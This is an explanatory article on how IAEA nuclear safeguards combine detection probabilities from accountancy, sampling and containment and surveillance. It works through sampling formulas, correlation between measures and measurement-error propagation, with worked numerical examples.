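# How IAEA safeguards combine detection probabilities, and when they treat measures as independent

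## Detection goals, detection probability and the meaning of independence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose statute entered into force in 1957. One of its tasks is to check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the technical measures it uses to do this are called safeguards. Most safeguards are based on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which every party without nuclear weapons accepts checks on all its nuclear material. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

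Inspectors can measure only some of the drums in a store and visit on only some days of the year, so they rely on cameras and seals between visits. Each of these measures has some chance of missing a theft by the state. Calculating that chance for one measure is often manageable, but calculating the chance that all of them miss the theft is harder, because it depends on whether they tend to fail separately or together.

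### What the IAEA must detect, how much and how soon

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for a state whose agreement covers all its nuclear material. Inspectors should detect any diversion of declared material from declared sites, any undeclared production or processing at those sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the state. Diversion here means removing material from peaceful use to make nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The model agreement for NPT states refers to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", and to deterring diversion by the risk of early detection, but gives no numerical values for the time, the quantities or the risk.

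The numbers came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that SAGSI, after several years of work, submitted estimates of the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability in 1977. SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluation, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such. In a booklet of the early 1980s, the IAEA acknowledged that nobody can deduce such figures from physical or technical axioms and that choosing them is partly a matter of policy.

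A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which matches an estimate in a 1967 United Nations report. This is larger than a critical mass (the minimum for an explosive chain reaction) because it allows for the material a weapon maker would lose in processing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon components | Timeliness goal |
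|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium, highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) or uranium-233 | 8 kg plutonium, 25 kg uranium-235 or 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 75 kg uranium-235, or 20 tonnes thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

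Cochran disputes the quantities. He would divide those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, and cites estimates that a one-kiloton weapon needs between 1 and 3 kg of plutonium, depending on the designer's skill. The dispute affects every detection probability in safeguards, because each one refers to a stated amount. A state that wants 8 kg from a store of 1 kg cans has to empty eight of them. If 1 kg is enough, it has to empty only one, and a random sample is much less likely to include that can than to include at least one of the eight.

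The timeliness goals started from the conversion times in the table, which assume a state that has already built its facilities and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. SAGSI advised a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, which the IAEA took to mean within a factor of one to three. The goals of one month, three months and a year come from the previous edition of the glossary, as quoted by Cochran. Cochran argues that a month is longer than a prepared state needs to shape metal into components, and far too short for diplomacy to stop that state. Cochran adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because resources were tight and member states were reluctant.

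Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the 1970s figures for these goals lasted 40 years with one change. In states where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, it lengthened the goal for spent fuel at reactors from three months to a year, on the assumption that it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. Loosening the checks on the fuel for this reason is sound only if the search for secret reprocessing does not fail in the same circumstances as those checks.

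The one-month goal is still in use. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency reminded Iran of it in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had interrupted inspections. The unverified stock included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reported that the IAEA still could not verify the stock in November 2026, seventeen months after inspections were interrupted.

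Even where access is good, the IAEA has had to adapt its goals to the plant. In the early 1980s, inspectors who counted items at a power reactor aimed to detect a single missing fuel assembly, which held at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. At a few plants processing low-enriched uranium, the IAEA had to set a goal of up to five significant quantities because of measurement error. Inspectors could still detect a smaller diversion, but with a lower probability.

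### The measures

IAEA safeguards are based on nuclear material accountancy. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas, records every transfer in and out, and periodically takes a physical inventory. Any difference between the inventory and the books is called material unaccounted for. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and independently measure a random sample of items. At a reactor, they mostly count and identify large fuel assemblies. At a plant that handles powders, solutions or gases, every measurement carries some error, which the IAEA put at around 1% of the material in the early 1980s. Inspectors there need a statistical test to judge whether a discrepancy is larger than measurement error would explain.

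Containment and surveillance (C/S) cover the time when no inspector is present. Containment is the walls, containers and lids that stop anyone from reaching the material unnoticed, and a seal on the lid shows whether somebody has opened it. Surveillance means cameras, monitors and direct observation. Together they maintain continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that material an inspector has verified has not changed. Accountancy alone could not meet the shorter timeliness goals, because a full inventory requires shutting down the process and cleaning out the equipment, and the IAEA estimated that plants could do at most four a year. Cameras over a spent-fuel pond provided more frequent checks, with an inspector reviewing the film every two or three months. A broken seal does not prove that material is missing, so the IAEA resolves such anomalies by measuring the material again.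 Where that is difficult, it normally applies two C/S devices instead of one.

Inspectors on site examine records, take measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras. For a routine inspection, the state usually gets at least 24 hours' notice if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice otherwise, though the IAEA may make some visits at random or without warning. It can also visit several facilities at once to guard against what it calls borrowing, in which a state moves material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice. The effectiveness of random visits depends on how often inspectors come and how long the evidence stays visible. A pipe that an operator can reconnect overnight leaves much less to find than a missing fuel assembly.

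### Detection, non-detection and false alarms

The detection probability is the chance that at least one test gives an alarm when a state has diverted a specified amount in a specified way. The non-detection probability, β, is one minus the detection probability. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that a test gives an alarm when nobody has diverted anything. For a single test with a fixed amount of data, raising the alarm threshold lowers α but raises β.

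The glossary's example of a suitable α is 1%. If inspectors run 100 such tests a year on honest operators, they should expect one false alarm a year on average, whether or not the tests are independent. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 63%. If they all rely on one instrument whose calibration drifts, the false alarms cluster, so many years have none and an occasional year has several.

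The probability of detecting a defect by sampling depends on two other probabilities. The selection probability is the chance that the sample contains at least one defect, meaning an item with less material than the operator declared. The identification probability is the chance that the measurement then reveals the defect. The IAEA gives three common verification levels, low, medium and high, with desired detection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A formula for random sampling converts the chosen level into a number of items to check. The achieved probability can be lower than the desired one because the measurement may miss a defect in the sample. At the 0.9 level, if the sample contains only one defect whenever it contains any, and the instrument reveals such a defect with probability 0.8, the detection probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

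A detection probability of 0.2 is far below the 0.90–0.95 that the IAEA aimed for in the early 1980s, but repeated checks can make up much of the difference. Five independent checks, each with a 0.2 chance of detecting the same diversion, have a combined chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. But if the state has hidden the diversion in a way that defeats either all five checks or none, the combined chance stays at 0.2.

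The same difficulty is worse when the measures are of different kinds. The IAEA stated in its early booklet that it could quantify detection probability only for accountancy. It had no satisfactory method for calculating how much containment and surveillance added, so it could not calculate the overall detection probability at plants that used both, as plants normally did.

### What independence means

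Safeguards documents mostly use "independent" to mean that the IAEA makes its own measurements rather than relying on the operator's claims. Two measures are statistically independent, for a given diversion strategy, if a miss by one does not change the other's chance of missing. An analyst can multiply their non-detection probabilities only if they meet this condition. Two measures may not meet it even if the IAEA carries them out entirely free of the operator's influence.

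Take two measures that each miss a certain diversion with probability 0.1. If they are independent, both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If their misses are correlated, the general formula is

P(both miss) = β₁β₂ + ρ√(β₁(1 − β₁) · β₂(1 − β₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two misses, counting a miss as 1 and a detection as 0. With ρ = 0.2 the second term is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, and the total is 0.028.

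| What the analyst knows about dependence | Probability that both miss | Combined detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| The measures are independent | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The correlation between misses is 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| Nothing | anywhere from 0 to 0.1 | anywhere from 0.9 to 1 |

A modest correlation lowers the combined detection probability only from 0.99 to 0.972, but it nearly triples the diverter's chance of getting through, because once the first measure has missed, the second misses 28% of the time instead of 10%. The last row follows from logic alone. The probability that both measures miss cannot exceed 0.1, because they cannot both miss more often than either one does, and it can be as low as zero, because one might always catch what the other misses. Adding more measures does not lower the upper limit. If three measures each miss one time in ten, independence gives a joint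 miss probability of 0.001, but an analyst who knows nothing about dependence still has to allow for 0.1.

### Where dependence comes from

Measures can share data, because much of the inspectors' work starts from the operator's declaration, which lists how many items exist and how much material each should hold. When the IAEA makes its own estimate of material unaccounted for, it uses the declared amounts to scale up its sample measurements, and it uses the operator's figure for any group of items that inspectors did not measure. A false figure for an unmeasured group therefore enters both the operator's balance and the inspector's unchanged.

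Measures can also share equipment or access. Two cameras on one power supply will both stop working if it fails. Shared access is a more serious problem, because inspections, seal checks and camera servicing all require the state to let people in. After the attacks of June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran, and by November it had reported a loss of continuity of knowledge over the previously declared material at the affected sites. Multiplying the miss probabilities of accountancy, surveillance and inspection would have given a badly wrong result there, because a single event had cut off all three.

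The remaining source of dependence is the diverter's choice of route. Suppose a plant has two diversion routes, and two measures that are independent on either route. Each measure misses with probability 0.02 on the first route and 0.18 on the second. An analyst who assumes that the diverter is equally likely to take either route will find that each measure misses 10% of the time, and may conclude that both miss 1% of the time. The true average is 1.64%, because both measures are more likely to miss on the second route. A diverter who knows the plant will take that route, where both miss 3.24% of the time. The definition of independence specifies a given strategy because measures that are independent on every route can still be correlated when averaged over routes.

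### Why the worst case matters more than the average

A state considering diversion studies the safeguards and can choose the route least likely to be detected. Its engineers know where the cameras point, its officials negotiated the inspection arrangements, and the IAEA publishes a list of concealment methods that includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies and tampering with seals. If three routes have detection probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.3, the average is about 0.75, but a well-informed diverter will take the third route and face a probability of only 0.3. The relevant figure for deterrence is therefore the worst-case detection probability, which is the probability of detection when the diverter uses its best strategy.

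An average would also need weights for how often a future diverter would choose each route, and there is no good source for them. In the early 1980s the IAEA wrote that it had not found a single diversion in twenty years. Larrimore counts five states whose compliance has since raised serious concerns: Iraq, North Korea, South Africa, Libya and Iran. Five cases are far too few to estimate the weights.

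The analyst should also combine the measures for each strategy before looking for the worst result across strategies. Taking each measure's worst case first can understate how effective measures with different weaknesses are together. In a variant of the two-route example, the first measure misses with probability 0.02 on the first route and 0.18 on the second, while the second measure does the reverse. Multiplying the two worst cases gives 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324, but the combined miss probability on either route is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036, because neither route offers the diverter both weaknesses.

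The IAEA has not applied worst-case reasoning to every diversion strategy. A state with many facilities could in theory take less than a significant quantity from each, staying under the detection goal everywhere. In its booklet, the IAEA judged this unattractive to the diverter, who would need the cooperation of many plants and their staff, and argued that countering it would require an inspection regime that states would never accept. That is probably reasonable, but it is a judgement about plausibility, and a worst-case figure covers only the strategies that the analyst has agreed to consider.

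## Random sampling of items, where independence comes from the draw

For most pairs of safeguards measures, an analyst has to work out whether they tend to miss the same diversion. Random sampling is an exception, because if an inspector selects items at random separately in each store, the draws are independent as long as nobody can predict or influence them. The analyst can then calculate the combined detection probability directly. IAEA (1982) set out most of the arithmetic in a technical manual on statistics, and the agency still uses almost the same formula.

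### From the draw to the sample size

Inspectors first sort the inventory into strata, which are groups of similar items such as drums of one kind of powder. Suppose that a stratum has N items and that D of them are defects. (This D is a count of items. The D statistic, which the IAEA calculates from measurement differences, is something else.) The inspector picks n items at random and measures them. The number of defects in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement, and the probability that the sample contains no defect is

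P(no defect in the sample) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Following the defects one at a time gives the same number in a more useful form. The first defect is outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it is, the second is one of the other N − 1 items, n of which are in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing through all the defects gives

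(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1)).

No factor is larger than the first, so the product is at most (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this upper limit equal to β, the acceptable non-detection probability, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

The goal amount M, usually one significant quantity, determines D. If the average item contains an amount x, a diverter who empties items completely needs M/x of them. A single defect in the sample counts as detection, because a plan that allows no defects requires the fewest measurements.

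In a store of 200 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each, a diverter needs ten cans to get 8 kg, so D = 10. For a detection probability of 0.9, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^0.1) = 41.1, so the inspector measures 42 cans. A detection probability of 0.5 would require 14 cans, and 0.2 only five. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training module from Los Alamos National Laboratory, matches the 0.9 level to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the 0.5 level to low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium. The 0.2 level is for checking seals on those less sensitive materials.

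A larger store requires a larger sample. Ten times as many cans would require 412 measurements, because the diverter still needs only ten cans and has more to choose from. The share of cans the inspector must measure also rises with the amount of material in each can. If each can held 4 kg, the diverter would need only two, and the inspector would have to measure more than two-thirds of the store.

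The formula can give a slightly larger sample than necessary. In the example, the exact hypergeometric calculation gives a detection probability of 0.911 for 42 cans, and 41 would be enough. Krieger and Burr, then both at the IAEA, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact sample size equals the formula's or is at most three items smaller in all cases relevant to safeguards. Saving three measurements matters if each requires sending material to a laboratory, but makes little difference if an inspector only has to hold a detector against a drum. Wendelberger (2022), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, warns that approximations used in nuclear audits can also give samples that are too small. The IAEA's formula cannot do that if, as it assumes, every item holds the same amount and the measurement recognises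 every defect in the sample, because the formula is based on an upper limit on the non-detection probability.

### Dividing a diversion among strata

A plant usually has several strata, and a diverter can take a little from each. Let a_k be the share of the goal amount that comes from stratum k. If taking the whole amount from that stratum would require D_k defects, taking the share a_k leaves a_k × D_k of them. The probability that the sample contains none is then about

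(1 − n_k/N_k)^(a_k × D_k) = β^(a_k).

Because the inspector draws each stratum's sample separately, the strata's non-detection probabilities multiply. Their exponents, which are the shares of the material taken from each stratum, add up to 1, so the overall non-detection probability is β however the diverter divides the material.

This is because each kilogram taken multiplies the diverter's chance of escaping detection by the same factor, whichever stratum it comes from. With a goal amount of 8 kg and β = 0.1, that factor is 0.1^(1/8), or about 0.75. A diverter who stops at 4 kg escapes detection with probability 0.32, compared with 0.1 for the full 8 kg.

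The exact calculation bears this out for stores like the one above, each with 200 cans of which inspectors measure 42.

| How the diverter takes ten cans | Non-detection probability by the rule | Exact non-detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from one store | 0.1 | 0.089 |
| Five from each of two stores | 0.316 × 0.316 = 0.1 | 0.304 × 0.304 = 0.092 |
| One from each of ten stores | 0.794^10 = 0.1 | 0.79^10 = 0.095 |

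Spreading the diversion across stores slightly raises the diverter's chance of escaping, but the extra can in the formula's sample keeps that chance from exceeding 0.1. If inspectors cut each sample to the 41 cans that suffice for a single store, a diverter who took one can from each of ten stores would escape with probability 0.101.

The IAEA's manual tests the rule on a fuel plant with seven strata, a goal amount of 1,500 kg of low-enriched uranium and β = 0.05. The formula gives sample sizes of 470 and 475 measurements in the two largest strata and between three and 15 in each of the others. Three very different ways of dividing the 1,500 kg among the strata give non-detection probabilities of 0.044, 0.049 and 0.043. The manual also reports that a game-theoretic calculation, in which the diverter picks the best split, gives nearly the same sample sizes.

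The argument also holds when the strata are in different plants. A state that emptied a few items at each of ten plants, taking a tenth of a significant quantity from each, would face the same overall detection probability as one that took everything from a single plant. So for this kind of diversion, sampling already covers the many-plant scenario that the IAEA dismissed as unattractive in the early 1980s, but only if inspectors sample every plant for the same goal amount and at the same level.

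One weak stratum can greatly increase the chance that a diversion goes undetected. In the manual's example, a diverter takes 60% of the goal amount by falsifying items. If β = 0.05 in every stratum, the diverter escapes detection with probability 0.05^0.6, or 0.17. If inspectors can reach only β = 0.5 in one large stratum, the diverter takes the full 60% from that stratum and escapes detection with probability 0.5^0.6, or 0.66.

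### Taking a little from many items

A diverter can take all or only part of the material in an item. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, in which all or most of the material is missing; partial defects, in which some fraction remains; and bias defects, in which only a small fraction is missing. In Geist's account, a yes-or-no radiation check finds gross defects, and a quantitative radiation measurement finds partial defects if the contents differ from the declaration by more than about 10%. Finding bias defects requires laboratory analysis accurate to better than 1%, which works only for bulk material because the laboratory needs a small sample.

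A diverter who takes less from each item must tamper with more items, so a small number of precise measurements is enough. The IAEA's manual uses γ for the largest fraction of an item's contents that could be missing without the cruder instrument detecting it. If an inspector tips a container to feel whether its weight is about right, γ might be 0.5. For an instrument with a relative error of 5%, the manual sets γ at four times that, or 0.2. The number of precise measurements is then N(1 − β^(γ/D)). In the stratum for the fuel plant's feed material, 12,000 items hold 20 kg of uranium each. A diverter who empties items needs 75 of them, and one who takes 20% from each needs 375. The inspector therefore makes 470 crude measurements and 96 precise ones.

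The manual makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the crude instrument always detects a shortfall above γ and never detects a smaller one. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, showed that better but still cautious approximations reduce the number of precise measurements needed. The detection probability still depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the diverter spreads it.

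Inspectors can also divide one random sample among several instruments. For 200 items, each containing 5 kg of uranium-235, and a detection probability of 0.5, the formula gives ten measurements. In Geist's example, the IAEA software assigns six of these to gross defects, three to partial defects and one to bias defects. All ten can reveal an empty item, because the more precise measurements also detect gross defects. Only four can reveal a partial defect, and only one can reveal a bias defect.

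Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, applied the same logic to spent fuel, which inspectors must verify with high confidence before the operator seals it into casks. They considered three instruments. A simple viewer for the blue Cerenkov glow of irradiated fuel takes three seconds per assembly, but detects a falsified assembly only if all its fuel pins are missing. A digital viewer takes a minute and detects one if at least 30% of the pins are missing. Gamma tomography, which maps the radiation from inside the assembly, takes seven minutes and can detect a single missing pin. These thresholds come from field trials and assume that the diverter has not inserted dummy pins with a similar signal.

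The main example is a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. The diverter does best by removing as many pins as possible without crossing the next threshold.

| Pins removed from each assembly | Assemblies needed for 8 kg | Instruments that recognise the defect | Measurements needed with those instruments for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14 | Tomography | 379 |
| 95 | 5 | Tomography and digital viewer | 922 |
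| 96 | 4 | All three | 1,094 |

The plan that covers all three rows with the least effort has 379 tomography measurements, 543 with the digital viewer and 172 with the simple viewer. An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours for the measurements alone, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Lowering the detection probability to 0.5 cuts this to 17 hours.

Checking every assembly does not ensure detection if the instrument used on most of them can miss the diversion. In an example from the same paper, a pond holds 2,000 assemblies with 4 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors examine 20 by tomography and the other 1,980 with the simple viewer. The detection probability is only about 3%, because the diverter can take 95 of the 96 pins from each of three assemblies and leave enough glow in each for it to pass the check with the viewer.

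The calculations assume that the diverter takes the same number of pins from each falsified assembly. In one test of this assumption, the diverter took four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others, in a pond where the inspection plan aimed for a detection probability of 0.5. The achieved probability was 0.91 if inspectors chose the tomography sample first. The paper gives 0.85 if they chose the digital viewer's sample first, but this looks like a mistake because it leaves out the chance that tomography finds one of the ten heavily stripped assemblies. Including that chance gives 0.91 again. The order cannot matter, since two separate random groups are equally random whichever the inspector picks first. The paper leaves open whether equal removal is always the diverter's best choice.

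A second example in the study shows a gap in the rule for dividing a diversion. The pond has 217 assemblies with 1.5 kg of plutonium each and 297 with 3 kg each. Krieger and colleagues chose samples that give a detection probability of at least 0.9 if the diverter takes all 8 kg from either group. If the diverter takes 2 kg from the first group and 6 kg from the second, the detection probability is only 0.881.

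The shortfall comes from rounding the number of defects up to a whole number. Taking 8 kg from the second group requires 2.67 assemblies, which rounds up to three, while taking 6 kg requires exactly two. A diverter who gets a quarter of the plutonium elsewhere therefore needs a third fewer defects in that group. The IAEA's 2022 glossary has the same shortfall because it rounds D up before applying the formula. The 1982 manual left the ratio unrounded, which restores the guarantee for every split because the number of defects can never be less than the material taken divided by the average content. For the second group, this raises the total sample from 160 assemblies to 172.

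### Selecting a defect and recognising it

So far, any defect in the sample counts as found if the instrument is capable of finding it. Real measurements sometimes miss. Suppose that each defect in the sample has the same identification probability p, and that whether the instrument recognises one defect has no bearing on the next. A given defect then escapes if it is outside the sample or if it is inside and the measurement misses it, and the overall non-detection probability is approximately

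(1 − p × n/N)^D.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how inspectors could search satellites for nuclear warheads, also arrives at this formula and calls it the basis of many verification regimes, including the IAEA's. For the store of 200 cans, with ten defects, 42 cans measured and p = 0.8, the formula gives a detection probability of 0.84. The exact value is 0.85, and a perfect instrument would raise it to 0.91. The difference between the instruments is small because a sample with any defects often has two or more, and the inspector has a separate chance of detecting each.

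The defects in a sample no longer have separate chances of being recognised if the measurements share an error. Suppose the instrument is properly calibrated at 80% of inspections, and at the rest reads so high that every defect passes. Each defect in the sample still has a 0.8 chance of being recognisable, but the defects are now either all recognised or all missed, and the detection probability falls to 0.8 × 0.911 = 0.73. Measuring all 200 cans would raise it only to 0.8, whereas with independent errors it would make detection almost certain. The IAEA calls an error that stays the same over a series of measurements a systematic error, and notes that repetition cannot reduce it.

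A calibration error also links strata whose samples inspectors drew separately. If the diverter takes five cans from each of two stores and inspectors use the same instrument at both, each store has a non-detection probability of 0.443. Multiplying gives 0.196, but the true figure is 0.274, because a bad calibration can make both inspections miss the diversion. In its manual, the IAEA multiplies the results of the crude and the precise measurements across all strata "since the tests are independent". Separate draws make the selection of items independent, but multiplying also requires the identification of defects to be independent, which the manual justifies only by assuming that each instrument detects every defect above its threshold.

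### When the draw is not random

Random selection gives every item the same chance of being in the sample, but inspectors can easily lose this property for the sake of convenience. The IAEA's glossary also lists systematic sampling, in which the inspector takes items at a fixed interval, for example every fifth one. Suppose an inspector samples 40 cans this way from the store of 200, choosing the starting point at random from the first five. A diverter who knows the method takes ten cans that are all a multiple of five places apart, so the inspector finds either all of them or none. The detection probability is 0.2, while a random sample of 40 would give 0.90. If the inspector uses the same starting point in a second store, a diversion split between the two still has a detection probability of 0.2, because either both samples detect it or neither does. Shelves that are hard to reach have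 a similar effect, because a diverter who notices that inspectors never climb to the top one can take cans only from there.

Advance knowledge of the sample is worse still, because the diverter then only has to leave the chosen items alone or repair them in time. The operator should therefore commit to a complete list of items before anyone knows which ones the inspector will measure. The IAEA follows this order in its short notice random inspections of fuel fabrication plants, where the operator sends operating data to an electronic mailbox in near real time and inspectors arrive on unpredictable dates.

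Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, worked out what happens when the party under inspection can influence the draw. They studied audits of private datasets, but they use the same hypergeometric formula. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and a sample of 100, a dishonest data holder escapes with probability 0.35. If the holder can secretly make five draws and present only the most favourable, the probability rises to 0.88. With fifty bad items it rises about fivefold, from 0.0045 to 0.022. They propose that the data holder register a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A random number that a public network issues a few seconds later then determines the sample, and a rule against registering twice under one name prevents repeated draws.

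IAEA inspectors draw their own samples, so a state cannot discard an unfavourable draw. But it could move good items into the chosen positions during the inspection. Inspectors guard against this with seals and cameras during the inventory check, so that they do not verify the same item twice. Sampling therefore relies partly on containment and surveillance, although the sampling calculations do not include them. If a seal fails during the check, the sample may no longer represent the store.

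Sampling also cannot show that the list is complete, because inspectors cannot select a can that is not on it. Karamuk and colleagues make the same point about datasets. In Geist's example of a reactor with 100 fuel assemblies, inspectors measure only five, but they count every item.

### Unequal items and tests on the whole sample

The formula uses the average content of an item, but a diverter who has the plant's records can take the fullest items. Suppose the 200 cans average 0.8 kg and eight of them hold 1 kg. Taking those eight instead of ten average cans lowers the detection probability of a 42-can sample from 0.911 to 0.854. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) studies this with a model in which the contents of each item vary at random and the diverter empties as few items as possible. The number of defects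 and the sample size required for a given detection probability are then both random. The paper therefore evaluates plans by the expected sample size, as a measure of cost, and by the expected probability of selecting a defect. Where contents vary a lot, an inspector can reduce the problem by sorting items into narrower strata.

Researchers have also looked for ways to get more information from the same measurements. Under the usual plan, inspectors compare each measured item with its declared value and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. This works poorly against bias defects. If every can in the stratum lacks an amount equal to half the standard deviation of the measurement error, no single can stands out. Averaging 42 differences reveals the shortfall because it makes purely random errors about 6.5 times smaller, so the shortfall is more than three times the standard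 deviation of the average. The stratum D statistic uses this effect by extrapolating the differences in the sample to the whole stratum.

In *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2019) used analysis and simulation to compare plans that use item-by-item tests, the overall difference (the D statistic), or both. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) studied the combination for the IAEA. They consider the D statistic better than item-by-item tests at detecting bias defects, and examined whether adding it would let inspectors measure fewer items and still reach the required detection probability.

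An analyst cannot calculate the two tests' combined detection probability by multiplying their non-detection probabilities, because both tests use the same items and measurements. If the sample happens to contain few defects, both tests are less likely to detect them. The second test also adds false alarms, so keeping the overall false alarm probability constant means raising the thresholds, which makes each test slightly less sensitive. The gain from adding the second test depends on how strongly the two results are correlated, and calculating it requires a model of the measurement errors.

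## Measurement errors and the material balance, where dependence is calculated

A model of measurement errors has to separate errors that differ from one measurement to the next from errors that many measurements share. The IAEA's 1982 manual gives the example of a plant that weighs 19 cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound used in enrichment, over four days. The standard deviation is 0.6 pounds for the scale's constant bias, 1.2 pounds for an error that changes from day to day, and 1.6 pounds for a random error that changes with every cylinder. If all three errors were independent from one cylinder to the next, the total weight would have a standard deviation of 9.1 pounds. The correct figure is 17.9 pounds, because the bias shifts all 19 measured weights by the same amount, and each day's error shifts all of that day's weights by the same amount.

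Independent random errors with standard deviation r in each of the 19 weights add 19r² to the variance of the total, because they partly cancel. An error with standard deviation s that all 19 weights share adds (19s)², or 361s². Analysts call this calculation error propagation. They can estimate both kinds of error by measuring reference standards and repeating measurements, so in this part of safeguards they can calculate dependence instead of guessing at it.

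### The error in a material balance

To close a material balance, a plant's operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = B + I − O − E,

where B is the inventory at the beginning of the period, I the inputs, O the outputs and E the inventory at the end. The operator has to measure every term. If it works out the plutonium in its waste by subtracting the product from the input, for example, the balance comes to zero whatever has happened to the material.

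Even a plant with no diversion almost never has a MUF of exactly zero, because measurements have errors, material can stay behind in pipes and vessels, and clerks make mistakes. The standard deviation of MUF, σ, covers only measurement error and assumes the instruments are working properly. A MUF too large for measurement error to explain is therefore not proof of diversion. According to the IAEA's manual, deciding whether a loss exceeds measurement error is fairly straightforward, but telling an innocent loss from a diversion is "quite a different problem".

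A simplified example of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, shows where the error comes from. Over one period, the plant takes in 400 kg of plutonium in 40 batches and sends out nearly all of it as product in 18 larger batches.

| Flow | Batches | Systematic error per batch (kg) | Random error per batch (kg) | Variance from systematic errors (kg²) | Variance from random errors (kg²) |
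|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 40 | 0.044 | 0.109 | 3.10 | 0.48 |
| Product | 18 | 0.082 | 0.191 | 2.18 | 0.66 |
| Waste | 16 | 0.030 | 0.052 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Total | | | | 5.51 | 1.18 |

The total variance is 6.68 kg², so σ is 2.59 kg. The random error in a single input batch is about two and a half times the systematic error, but over 40 batches the systematic error contributes more than six times as much variance as the random error because it does not average out.

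Shared errors can also cancel. The plant measures its vessels in the same way at both inventories, so a constant bias affects B and E equally and cancels in the balance. In another of the manual's examples, a uranium fuel plant can record its product at the enrichment the supplier stated for the feed, and use its own measurements only as a check. An error in the supplier's figure then affects both input and output and mostly cancels. If the plant records its own measurements of the product instead, two unrelated errors remain, and the standard deviation of the uranium-235 balance rises from 6.0 to 11.0 kg.

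### The smallest detectable loss

An analyst tests a balance by raising an alarm if MUF exceeds a threshold. Suppose that measurement errors follow a normal distribution and that z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so that z(0.95) is 1.645. A threshold of z(1 − α) × σ gives a false alarm probability of α. If someone has removed an amount L, the average MUF rises from zero to L, and the balance stays below the threshold with probability

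β = Φ(z(1 − α) − L/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for L gives the smallest loss that the test detects with probability 1 − β:

L = (z(1 − α) + z(1 − β)) × σ.

With α and β both at 5%, this is 3.29σ. For the reprocessing plant it comes to 8.5 kg, slightly more than a significant quantity of plutonium.

The manual applies the same test to a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium. The plant takes in about 1,536 kg of plutonium a year, and σ is 3.28 kg. At α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 5.4 kg, so a loss of 3 kg has only a 23% chance of triggering an alarm. The smallest loss the test would detect with 95% probability is 10.8 kg.

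Repeating measurements does little to improve these figures. If the reprocessing plant eliminated all its random errors, σ would fall only from 2.59 to 2.35 kg, and the smallest detectable loss from 8.5 to 7.7 kg. Inspectors also gain little from extra measurements. The manual compares two inspection plans for the mixed-oxide plant, one with 427 samples and the other with 287 samples and 653 weighings. Both give a detection probability of 0.172 for a diversion of 5 kg hidden by small falsifications. The exact match is partly luck, but systematic errors account for almost 90% of the variance, so no realistic number of extra samples would change the result much.

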